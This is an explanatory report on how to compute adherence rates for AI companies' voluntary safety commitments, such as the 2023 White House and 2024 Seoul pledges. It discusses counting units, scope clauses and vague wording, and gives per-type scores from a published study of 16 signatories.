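# Counting Kept and Broken AI Safety Commitments by Type

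## What is an adherence rate, and which AI safety promises can have one?

An adherence rate is the share of promises due by a given date that a company, or a group of companies, has kept. In AI safety, these promises are commitments, which are public statements by a company that it will do, or refrain from doing, something that affects the safety of AI. Companies have made many of them since 2023, often at a government's invitation, including promises to test models before release, protect them from theft, mark AI-generated pictures and publish reports on what their systems can and cannot do. Most of these commitments are voluntary. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that companies face no penalty for ignoring voluntary measures, and that a public pledge can give the illusion of action where nothing has changed.

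Critics of the industry often respond with breach lists, running records of alleged broken promises. These lists leave out kept promises, so readers can't tell from them how often companies keep their word. Suppose company A has broken 10 of the 100 promises it made that have fallen due, and company B has broken 3 of 4. Company A has more entries on the list, but it kept 90 percent of its promises, while B kept 25 percent. Companies that make more promises will tend to have more breaches listed, and a company that never promised anything will have no entries.

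The formula that corrects for this is short:

adherence rate = commitments kept ÷ commitments that applied and had fallen due

The denominator of an adherence rate is the number of cases in which a company could have kept or broken a commitment. It is 100 for company A and 4 for company B. When it is zero because nothing has fallen due yet, there is no rate. When it is small, one correction can change the rate a lot. If one of B's three breaches turns out to be a misunderstanding, B's rate rises from 25 to 50 percent, while the same correction raises A's by one percentage point.

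A single rate for a whole company does not show which kinds of commitments it broke. All ten of A's breaches might concern the protection of its models against theft, and its rate would still be 90 percent. Computing a separate rate for each commitment type is therefore more informative. A commitment type is a group of commitments about the same activity, such as security or public reporting.

### Five decisions behind every rate

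To get the two numbers in the formula, a scorer has to make five decisions, about the unit, the applicable cases, the evidence, the scale and the date. Another invented case shows how much these decisions affect the rate. A company promises that outside experts will test every major new model before release, and over the next year it releases five models. Public documents show an outside test for the first three, although the testers of the third finished a week after its release. There is no public information on whether outside experts tested the fourth. The company admits that it released the fifth without an outside test.

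The unit of count is whatever the scorer treats as one case, such as a whole pledge, one clause of it, one company's duty under it, or one occasion when it fell due. If the unit is the whole pledge, the company scores 0 out of 1 because it broke the pledge with the fifth model. If the unit is a single release, and the scorer overlooks the late test and credits only what public documents show, the company scores 3 out of 5, or 60 percent.

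Scorers must also decide which cases belong in the denominator. If the promise covered only major models and the fifth model was a small update to an older one, that release drops out and the score becomes 3 out of 4, or 75 percent. Scorers can also exclude entire companies. A company that makes no image generator has no generated images to mark, so a scorer may rate that commitment "not applicable" and leave it out of the count. The alternative, known as vacuous satisfaction, is to credit the company for a promise it had no occasion to break, which raises the rate without reflecting anything the company did.

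A scorer has to decide how to count the fourth model, because public evidence doesn't show whether the company kept or broke its commitment. Counting the commitment as broken keeps the rate at 3 out of 5, excluding it gives 3 out of 4, and counting it as kept gives 4 out of 5. The scorer also has to decide which sources to trust, since a company's own documents, press reports and leaks may conflict.

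The late test of the third model is an example of partial compliance, which means meeting only part of a commitment or meeting it late. On a scale that allows half marks, the company scores 2.5 out of 5, or 50 percent. Some scorers avoid half marks by splitting a commitment into indicators, each a single yes-or-no question, such as "Did outside experts test the model?" and "Did they finish before release?"

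Finally, the rate depends on when the count closes. A scorer who closed it after the third release would have found 3 promises kept out of 3. So the same company's conduct over the same year can yield a rate anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, even if the scorers agree on every fact.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In the summer of 2023, President Biden's administration secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, the first major set of safety promises such companies had made to a government. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed on 21 July 2023 (AGORA's archived copy of the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed on 12 September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments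 from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024).

In plain words, and in the order of the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September 2023 text, the companies undertook to:

1. Red-team their models, which means testing them by trying to make them behave harmfully, with outside experts as well as their own staff. The tests should cover bias, help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, control of physical systems and a model's ability to copy itself.
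2. Work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities, and about attempts to get round safeguards, with other companies and with governments. For this they would set up or join a forum.
3. Invest in protecting unreleased model weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and whoever copies them has the model. Only staff whose job requires it should have access, and the company should run a programme to detect insider threats.
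4. Reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses, through bounties, contests or prizes.
5. Develop ways for users to tell that a sound recording or a picture came from an AI system, such as a watermark or a record of origin, along with a tool for checking whether the company's own system made it.
6. Publish a report on every significant new model, with its capabilities and limits, its suitable and unsuitable uses, the safety tests and their results, and its effects on fairness and bias.
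7. Prioritise research on the risks of AI to society, including discrimination and loss of privacy. The companies also agreed to empower their trust and safety teams and to protect children.
8. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, for example climate change and the early detection of cancer, and support education about AI.

Each of the eight items concerns one activity, so they can serve as commitment types with little rearrangement, but they vary greatly in how firm they are. The signatories promise to publish a report for each significant release within the text's scope, and a reader can check whether the report exists. "Invest", "prioritise" and "work toward" describe effort without specifying an amount. On a literal reading, a company that spends anything on the security of its weights has invested in it.

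A short clause defining which models a commitment covers has a large effect on the denominator. The first version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applies commitments that mention particular models only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, which includes GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company could release a new model somewhat weaker than GPT-4 without having to red-team it or report on it. For the September wave, the White House changed the comparison to the most advanced model of the company making the commitment, so a company far behind the leaders still has duties whenever it surpasses its own best model. Neither version covers a smaller, cheaper model that falls short of its maker's best.

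The September text is also less strict. It adds a sentence recognising that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in developing AI, and the red-teaming topics now apply only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". These changes give a scorer some support for marking a commitment "not applicable" for, say, a company that mostly builds products on other firms' models.

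The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, but no one had the job of deciding when that had happened. Wang and colleagues note that the rescission of Biden's executive order on AI did not undo the companies' promises.

### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. "Frontier AI" here means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists 16 signatories. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, IBM and Cohere. The other seven were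 xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung Electronics, China's Zhipu.ai, and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute. On 7 February 2025, the UK government added Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.ai to the pledge's official page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that day. Nvidia had also signed the White House commitments, so ten of the 20 companies on the Seoul list have signed both pledges.

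The central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in France in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which model capabilities are dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains the full text, which describes in eight numbered paragraphs what the companies' approach should include. The companies agreed to assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below them, and not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not. In the remaining paragraphs, they agreed to keep investing in this work, assign internal responsibilities and staff, be transparent with the public, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders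 take part. They need not disclose information if doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

A scorer who pools the White House and Seoul pledges has to decide whether a promise that a company repeats is one commitment or two. The opening part of the Seoul text contains all eight White House commitments in slightly shortened form, so companies such as Google and IBM promised much the same list twice. Mistral AI and Samsung, which never signed the White House pledge, took on that list only in Seoul.

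Some companies had frameworks before Seoul. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic released its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. A later edition, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. Under its similar *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a few areas of capability, including biology and cybersecurity, and sets levels within each. A model at the "High" level in biology could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

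An adherence rate can measure the share of Seoul signatories that published a framework on time, or the share of promises inside those frameworks that the companies kept. The second rate is much harder to compute, partly because companies rewrite the frameworks. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy between September 2023 and the summer of 2026.

The frameworks are also becoming less voluntary. A California law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, as METR explains. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation, including internal practices that go beyond the law. A count of kept and broken promises is still the relevant measure for those practices.

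### The missing test and the missing checker

The White House and Seoul texts include neither a test for whether a company has fulfilled its commitments nor a designated checker. Wang and colleagues make both points about the White House commitments, and had to write their own yes-or-no questions to score the signatories. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, likewise scored a 2024 accord on AI in elections as an outside party. The Seoul companies did agree that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, but the result would not settle whether a company had kept the rest of the pledge.

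The frameworks are more mixed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes them for containing commitments so vague that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company kept them.

Some companies have nonetheless provided for a checker. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for instance, has a section on external review of the company's risk reports, including rules for selecting the reviewers.

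Newer joint pledges go further by including independent evaluation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Each company is to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether its safety controls operate as intended, according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the signatories announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which ten companies had signed by 9 November, builds on the Seoul commitments and also includes independent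 third-party evaluation. Both pledges are only weeks old, so they can't yet have a meaningful adherence rate.

A promise can have an adherence rate if someone can list the occasions on which it fell due and decide, from evidence, what happened on each. The Seoul promise to publish a framework fits this best, since it has a deadline and results in a public document. Promises to report on new models also qualify, once a scorer has decided which releases count. Promises to secure model weights are harder to score, because the duty is continuous and companies have good reasons to keep the details secret. The promise to help with society's greatest challenges has no due date, and almost any charitable project would satisfy it. The promise to halt a model whose risks the company cannot control falls due only when such a model exists, so it has no adherence rate until then.

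## What counts as one commitment?

The sixth White House commitment, on public reporting, consists of a heading and three sentences. Depending on the unit, a scorer can count it as 1, 7, 16, or 112 cases, or as a number of cases that was still unknown when the companies signed.

The companies promise in the heading to report publicly on what their models can and cannot do and which uses are suitable, and to discuss risks to society. They then acknowledge that users should understand the systems they use, which creates no obligation. Next, they commit to publishing reports "for all new significant model public releases within scope". The closing sentence lists the contents of these reports: safety evaluations, significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

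The pledge as a whole is one case for the industry, or 16 if each signatory's duty counts separately. Wang and colleagues split it into seven indicators: capabilities, limitations, suitable uses, unsuitable uses, safety evaluations, societal risks and adversarial testing. That makes 112 cases across the 16 companies. Three indicators come from the heading and four from the list of contents. None comes from the sentence about "all new" releases, although that sentence makes the duty recur. The scorers instead looked at each company's flagship, its most prominent or capable model at the end of 2024, and they acknowledge that other models may also be in scope. If a company reported fully on its flagship but published nothing about two other qualifying models, it would score seven out of seven despite keeping its promise for only one of three releases.

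The seventh commitment, which is not triggered by a release, appears under a heading about research on societal risks. In it, the companies "commit generally" to strengthening their trust and safety teams, furthering research on AI safety, improving privacy, keeping children safe and managing the risks of AI proactively. Grammatically, this is one promise with five objects. Wang and colleagues made four indicators from it, which gives 64 cases across the 16 companies. The companies earned 35 of the 64 possible points, or 55 percent. Only Google earned all four of its points, so if the whole pledge counts as one commitment, one company in 16 kept it, or about 6 percent.

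Neither managing risks proactively nor the heading has its own indicator, and Adobe lost a point as a result. The heading mentions research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination, and Adobe does research on fairness, but the scorers did not consider this AI safety research. Adobe would probably have satisfied an indicator based on the heading.

Splitting a text into indicators also sets how much weight each commitment gets. In an average over all 30 indicators, public reporting counts seven times and rewards for outside testers count twice, largely because the White House wrote a longer list for reporting.

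### Promises joined by "and" or "or"

Researchers who track government promises have written rules for splitting sentences into commitments. A group at the University of Toronto has checked since 1996 whether the G7 countries do what their summit documents promise, and the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) sets out its method. The manual defines a commitment as an action, a goal, or both. The word "and" generally divides a sentence into two commitments unless the parts are very similar, but "or" does not, because either part would be enough to keep the promise. A list after "including" does not automatically count as several commitments. For example, the Toronto researchers count a 2016 summit promise to tackle all sources of terrorist financing, including extortion, bank looting and kidnapping for ransom, as one commitment.

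The rules still leave room for judgement. Under the manual, several measures that serve one goal usually count as one commitment. But the manual's own example, a pledge to reduce dependence on imported energy through conservation and alternative sources, counts as two because each measure is distinct enough to check.

Under these rules, the sixth White House commitment is probably a single promise to publish a report, with a list of what the report should contain. The seventh would split into five commitments if each part is precise enough to count.

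The fourth commitment shows how the reading of "or" can change a score. The companies agreed to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programmes. Wang and colleagues turned these alternatives into two indicators and gave half marks to companies that did one of them. Adobe extended an existing programme to its image generator, Firefly, and scored 50 percent, though it had done what the plain wording required. The average for this commitment across the 16 companies is 34 percent. Eight companies did at least one of the two, so the average would be 50 percent if either counted as full compliance.

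### Conditional promises

Many of the most important promises in safety frameworks take the form "if a model reaches X, we will do Y". In formal logic, such a statement is true if no model has reached X. A scorer who followed this logic would credit every company whose models have not reached X with keeping its promise, a problem called vacuous satisfaction. The usual remedy is to treat the promise as not yet due.

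That remedy has a gap, because the company usually decides whether X has happened. A company that never tests its models for a dangerous capability will never find one, so it will never have to do Y. It is therefore better to count two duties. The company must check whether each model the promise covers has reached X, and it must do Y if it finds that one has. A company that skips the test has then broken the first duty, even if nobody ever learns what the model could do.

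AI Lab Watch, a website that lists AI companies' commitments, recommends conditional promises for two situations. Because people disagree about how dangerous AI is, a company can promise to take safety measures if particular warning signs appear. And if a measure is costly and would achieve little if one company took it alone, the company can promise to act once it has assurance that all the other leading developers will too. The site recommends that the company also explain how it could get this assurance. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot tell when the company must act. AI Lab Watch also recommends that companies distinguish their plans from binding commitments. Scorers need to make the same distinction, because a company that changes a plan has not broken a commitment.

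Some conditions are easy to miss. The White House companies agreed to develop watermarks or records of origin for audio and visual content, but only for content from systems introduced after the watermarking system is ready. Each company controls that date, and the longer it takes to finish its watermark, the fewer of its products the duty covers.

### Aims and efforts

When a clause promises only an effort, the scorer has to decide what counts as keeping it. Under a literal reading, a few meetings about a future arrangement would fulfill the promise to "work toward" sharing information about dangerous capabilities. Wang and colleagues gave points only if a company shared information that was not already public, and did so mainly for the sake of safety. For sharing with governments, they also required a lasting arrangement that the company had entered on its own initiative. Testimony before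 the Senate did not qualify. A company still working toward such an arrangement scores zero, although it is doing what it promised.

The wording "commit generally" left the scorers to devise nearly the whole test themselves. To judge whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, they looked for a named team and signs that it has adequate resources or authority. For protecting children, they accepted partnerships with organisations that combat child sexual abuse material, but not funding outside research on it. Meta earned this point for working with two such organisations, even though end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The scorers had decided to credit constructive steps regardless of what else a company was doing.

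These choices are reasonable, and Wang and colleagues published them. But the resulting rate depends heavily on where they set the threshold, and other scorers could read the same text correctly and set it elsewhere. Wang and colleagues themselves question whether commitments this general are meaningful.

### The same promise in several agreements

The Seoul text repeats the White House list, so pooling the two inflates the denominator. The eight commitments make 128 company-level cases for the 16 White House signatories and 160 for the 20 companies on the Seoul list. Ten companies signed both, so 80 of the 288 cases are repeats that count those companies' conduct twice. Removing the repeats leaves 208 cases.

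Companies treat such promises as one body of work. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) covers its pledges from both the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits. It cites the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI first published in December 2023, five months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic has a web page that matches its commitments to its actions. Wang and colleagues praise the page for showing where commitments overlap, such as the promises to assess risks that appear in the White House, G7 and Seoul texts.

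Political scientists face the same problem when two parties make the same election promise. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) calls two pledges similar if keeping one would mean keeping the other at least in part. For example, a pledge to cut a tax rate from 20 to 15 percent is similar to a pledge to cut it to 17.5 percent. The paper's statistical models count a pledge once even if several governing parties made it.

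The rule applies to AI companies if the two promises cover the same models, but often they do not. The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models. When a company far behind the leaders beats its own previous best model, the September 2023 wording of the White House commitments applies but the Seoul commitments do not, so there are not two duties to merge.

### Which models a promise covers

Five of the eight White House commitments contain a limit to models or systems "in scope" or "within scope": those on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for outside testers, marking AI-generated content, and public reporting. The other three do not.

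In July 2023 the White House set the capability threshold for its AI commitments at "the current industry frontier". Its examples were GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2. Ee and O'Brien's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* describes this explicit focus on frontier models as notable. The think tank CNAS (2023) pointed out that the commitments seemed to exclude specialised systems without GPT-4's breadth and any new model no more capable than GPT-4.

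The word "current" is ambiguous. It can refer to July 2023, which permanently sets the threshold at about the level of GPT-4, or to the day of each release, which raises the threshold whenever a new model sets a record. The White House avoided part of this problem in September by using the company's own best model as the comparison instead. The table shows the results for four hypothetical releases.

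| Release | July wording, bar moves with the industry | July wording, bar fixed at GPT-4 | September wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading company's new best model, stronger than any rival | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trailing company's new best model, stronger than GPT-4 but behind the leaders | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| A trailing company's new best model, weaker than GPT-4 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
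| A leading company's small, cheap model, stronger than GPT-4 but weaker than its own best | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |

The September wording extends to the trailing companies, as one would expect of a text that the White House prepared for firms such as Cohere and Stability. But if the July threshold is fixed, the July wording covers cheap models that the September wording leaves out, and a cheap model may have far more users than an expensive one.

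The September wording has no separate comparison for image generators, and an image generator is hardly "overall more powerful" than the same company's best chatbot. OpenAI, which signed the July commitments, said in its update for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit that its tests of DALL-E 3 were within the scope of its commitments. That fits the July text, which refers to DALL-E 2, better than the September text. The September wording also leaves a gap for a company's first model, because the company has no earlier model to compare it with.

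Wang and colleagues avoided most of these difficulties by scoring one flagship per company. Both texts support this choice, since the September text is about each company's most advanced model and the July text names several flagships. However, their figures don't cover how companies treated their other releases.

### How political scientists count election promises

The best-tested definition of a single commitment comes from research on election pledges. Thomson, Royed and colleagues brought together specialists on 12 countries who had been using different definitions, and the group agreed on a common one. A pledge commits a party to "one specific action or outcome", and researchers must be able to establish clearly whether it happened. Softer phrases such as "we support" and "we favor" count if the party backs the action unequivocally. Even a firm promise doesn't count if no evidence could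 settle whether it was kept, so the researchers classify "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" as rhetoric.

They then measured how well people can apply the definition. Nine researchers independently marked the pledges in part of the Canadian Conservative Party's 2008 manifesto, and between them found 99. For each pair of researchers, the measure was:

agreement = statements that both marked as pledges ÷ statements that at least one of the nine marked as a pledge

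Agreement averaged 74 percent. This measure is strict because a statement that only one person marked lowers the figure for every pair. In single-country tests that used the same definition, agreement ranged from 80 percent in Ireland to 94 percent in Sweden.

Deciding whether a party had kept a pledge was easier than deciding what counted as a pledge. Seven researchers sorted 40 pledges into fully, partially and not fulfilled, helped by a shared file of evidence, and pairs of researchers agreed 93 percent of the time on average. The two scorers of the White House commitments initially agreed on 75.6 percent of their yes-or-no decisions, and Wang and colleagues name ambiguous wording as a core source of disagreement. The two figures come from different procedures, but higher agreement on pledges would be expected if the pledge researchers had removed much of the ambiguity before scoring.

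The 2016 manuscript's data set contains 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns, and the journal version by Thomson and colleagues (2017) covers over 20,000 from 57. According to the manuscript, parties that entered government at least partially fulfilled 5,044 of 8,547 pledges, or 59 percent. British governing parties reached 86 percent. Sweden's single-party minority governments reached 87 percent, compared with 68 percent for its majority coalition. Parties that governed alone generally kept more of their pledges than parties in coalitions. Naurin, Royed and Thomson also conclude in *Party Mandates and Democracy* that governments act on a majority of pledges in most countries, most of the time.

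Of the 8,547 pledges in the same data, 755 were promises to keep things as they were, and governing parties fulfilled 89 percent of those. Without these pledges, the overall fulfillment rate falls from 59 to 56 percent. This matters for scoring AI companies because they also promise what they already do. OpenAI had outside experts test GPT-4 before its release, and GPT-4 was already on the market when the company signed a commitment to outside testing in July 2023. Such a promise is useful because it makes the practice harder to stop, but it is easier to keep than a promise to start something new.

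Researchers can close the count of election pledges when a government's term ends, but the White House AI commitments run until regulation replaces them. This difference affects the denominator. Pledge researchers have started to study promises that outlast an electoral term, as in Juha Ylisalo's chapter in *Democratic Mandates* (Thomson, 2027).

### Which White House clauses would pass

The table applies the pledge researchers' definition to the September 2023 text. It is one reading, and another coder would move a few entries.

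| Commitment | Clauses that pass | Clauses that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models with the company's own staff and outside experts; disclose the testing procedures | Advance research on red-teaming and AI safety |
| 2. Information sharing | Establish or join a forum on safety standards | Work toward sharing information; engage closely with governments |
| 3. Model weights | Restrict access to staff who need it; run an insider-threat programme | Invest in security |
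| 4. Outside testers | Offer rewards, or add AI systems to an existing bug bounty programme | None |
| 5. AI-generated content | Develop watermarks or records of origin; develop a tool that recognises the company's own output | None |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish a report on each significant new model, with the listed contents | None |
| 7. Societal risk research | None | All |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | None | All |

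Three more clauses are doubtful, each because of a qualifier. The companies commit to giving "significant attention" to five areas of risk in their red-teaming, keeping weights in an "appropriately secure" environment, and working with others on a technical framework for identifying AI content "as appropriate". Of the 30 indicators that Wang and colleagues used, 17 rest on clauses that pass, three on doubtful ones and ten on clauses that fail. One of the ten covers whether a company's forum shares information about risks, but in the White House text the forum only "can" do so.

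The pledge researchers accept the verb "support", but the eighth commitment fails because supporting education or research in general is not one specific action. "Protecting children", in the seventh, has the same defect as respect for families.

A clause can meet the definition of a commitment and still be hard to score. For example, the evidence for a clause about access to model weights is inside the company, whereas researchers who study political pledges can usually consult laws, decrees and budgets.

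### The case for counting vague promises

A strict definition excludes many statements that the public regards as promises. In *When Is A Pledge A Pledge?*, Krishnarajan and Jensen (2021) ran three survey experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Britain and Denmark. Respondents regarded a statement as a promise if it seemed sincere and realistic, whether or not anyone could check it. But they were unwilling to hold their own party to account, even for statements they considered pledges. In a doctoral thesis, Mueller compared the nine pledge scholars with more than 90 people recruited online and found that the scholars had a much narrower idea of a promise. The two groups' answers became more similar once Mueller accounted for how vague each sentence was.

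Counting only testable promises also gives companies an incentive to be vague. A promise like "We will protect children" can never be counted as broken, so it can't hurt a company's rate, while a competitor that names a measure and a date takes that risk.

Naurin (2014) tested whether the choice of definition distorts the measured rate of fulfilment. Three common definitions of an election promise gave much the same rate for Swedish governments, so researchers can estimate the overall rate from a subset of promises. This is good evidence that a strict definition need not bias the overall rate, though it comes from one country and scholars wrote all three definitions.

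It offers less help with rates by type, because the vague clauses in the White House text cluster in a few types. A strict scorer keeps one firm clause on information sharing and none on societal risk research or society's greatest challenges, and evidence about watermarks can't show how companies treat their trust and safety teams. The report should list those last two types as "no testable promise" beside the rates for the others. Vague wording then doesn't improve a company's score, and readers can see how much of its pledge was too vague to score.

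## How did researchers score the 2023 White House commitments, and what did each type get?

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories on all eight White House commitments, including the vague ones. Together, the companies earned 92 percent of the available points for marking AI-generated content, 23 percent for securing model weights, and between 34 and 64 percent for each of the other six types. The four researchers, from Brown, Harvard and Stanford, released the study in August 2025, revised it in September and published a shorter version in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference in October. They describe it as the first comprehensive analysis of how companies carried out these commitments.

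### From eight commitments to 480 marks

The researchers split the White House text into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt, with two to seven indicators per commitment. Scoring 16 companies on every indicator makes 480 cases. A company gets a 1 if its public documents are enough to show that it did what the indicator describes. A 0 means only that the researchers did not find enough evidence.

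The score for a commitment type follows from these marks:

type score = points earned ÷ (number of indicators × 16 companies)

Red-teaming has three indicators and therefore 48 cases. The companies earned 17 points, so the score is 35 percent.

This is close to an adherence rate, except that inapplicable commitments stay in the denominator. When a commitment could not apply to a company, the researchers awarded the points by default. Eight companies have flagship models that produce neither sound nor pictures, so each received all four points for marking AI-generated content. Palantir received all three points for securing model weights because, to the researchers' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models.

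The researchers scored each company using only what it had published about itself, such as blog posts, technical reports, usage policies and safety frameworks. They excluded leaks, press reports and outside analyses. They considered this fair because each company then controls its own score by deciding what to publish. A newspaper report that a company had skipped its safety tests therefore could not have lowered that company's score.

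The researchers began with each company's main documents. For each of the 480 cases, they then asked the AI search engine Perplexity what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and checked the pages it linked to. They reviewed hundreds of documents and published a reason for every mark. The cutoff was 31 December 2024, although the reference list gives an access date of May 2025 for a few pages, including the one used as evidence for Amazon's bug bounty point.

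For indicators about a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Meta's Llama 3.3. They used two software platforms in place of models, Palantir's AIP and Scale AI's Donovan. Palantir received default points for model weights, but Scale AI scored zero.

Two of the researchers marked all 480 cases independently, each giving a source and a quotation for every mark. They agreed on 363 cases, or 75.6 percent, which the researchers call substantial agreement. Two people tossing coins would agree about half the time, so this rate is roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. All four researchers settled the other 117 cases by discussion. They also wrote the detailed criteria as they went, in response to their disagreements. That probably made the final marks more consistent, but they report no second round in which new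 scorers applied the finished criteria.

### How high the bar was

The finished criteria are stricter than the White House text in some places and more lenient in others.

The companies had promised a detailed red-teaming regime that draws on independent experts for all major releases within the commitments' scope. To earn the point for external red-teaming, a company had to describe a structured exercise devoted to it and what the outside testers did. IBM had an outside firm test its Granite models but did not explain how the firm worked, so it scored zero. Salesforce reported two outside exercises and scored zero for the same reason. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability each earned the point by taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a 2023 event involving several companies. They received four of the eight points that the researchers awarded for this indicator. The event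 cannot have tested the flagship models of Cohere, Nvidia and Stability, because those came out in 2024.

The criterion for reporting safety evaluations is stricter than the promise. The companies agreed to report the evaluations they conducted, including in areas such as dangerous capabilities. The researchers gave the point only for evaluations of severe risks, such as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or child safety. Cohere, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia had all published safety test results but scored zero because their tests did not cover such weapons. On a literal reading, a company that ran no weapons tests had none to report, so it kept its promise about reporting even if it broke the one about red-teaming.

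The standard for protecting children was lower, and Meta met it through two partnerships despite the encryption on its platforms. The researchers describe their standard for the vague indicators as the minimum viable one for public accountability, so the 11 companies that earned this point may differ greatly in how well they protect children.

### The scores for each type

The companies earned 256 of the 480 points, or 53 percent, though the abstracts of different versions give 52 and 54 percent. The table shows the score for each type and how many of the 16 companies earned each indicator.

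| Commitment type | Score | Companies that earned each indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | Marks on pictures and video 15; detection tool 15; work on a shared standard 15; marks on sound 14 |
| Public reporting | 64% | Capabilities 16; unsuitable uses 15; limitations 12; suitable uses 12; societal risks 7; safety evaluations 5; results of adversarial testing 5 |
| Societal risk research | 55% | AI safety research 12; child protection 11; privacy 10; trust and safety team 2 |
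| Information sharing | 53% | Joining a forum 16; sharing with companies 9; forum that shares information on risks 7; sharing with government 2 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | Outside experts 8; own staff 7; all listed risk areas 2 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | Research and development 9; education and training 8; helping citizens understand AI 0 |
| Rewards for outside testers | 34% | AI systems in an existing bug bounty programme 7; new bounty, contest or prize 4 |
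| Model weight security | 23% | Security controls 5; limits on access 4; insider-threat programme 2 |

A type's average can hide large differences between its indicators. These differences are largest in information sharing, public reporting and societal risk research.

**Information sharing.** All 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government. Both had signed agreements giving the institute access to new models before and after release.

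Nine companies earned the point for sharing information with other companies. Six belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. IBM and Salesforce qualified through another industry group, the AI Alliance. The ninth, Scale AI, has the point in the table of scores but not in the researchers' written explanation. The six Frontier Model Forum members also earned the point for a forum that shares information on risks. The researchers based 30 of the 34 points for this type on group membership, and they did not have to identify any particular warning or finding that one company had passed to another.

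**Public reporting.** Companies earned 86 percent of the points for reporting capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses, but only 35 percent for reporting societal risks, safety evaluations and adversarial testing. Wang and colleagues point out that the market rewards companies for reporting capabilities. Companies could earn the point for unsuitable uses with ordinary terms of service, and only Apple missed it. Amazon, Google and Meta described how they did adversarial testing but did not publish the results. OpenAI published its results but missed the points for limitations and suitable uses, which 12 other companies earned.

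**Red-teaming.** The score is low partly because companies described their work in too little detail. Nine companies did not get the point for red-teaming by their own staff, but six of them had reported some red-teaming. Salesforce had conducted 19 internal exercises but scored zero because it did not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the criterion required. Stability did not get the point because it did not distinguish between internal and external testing.

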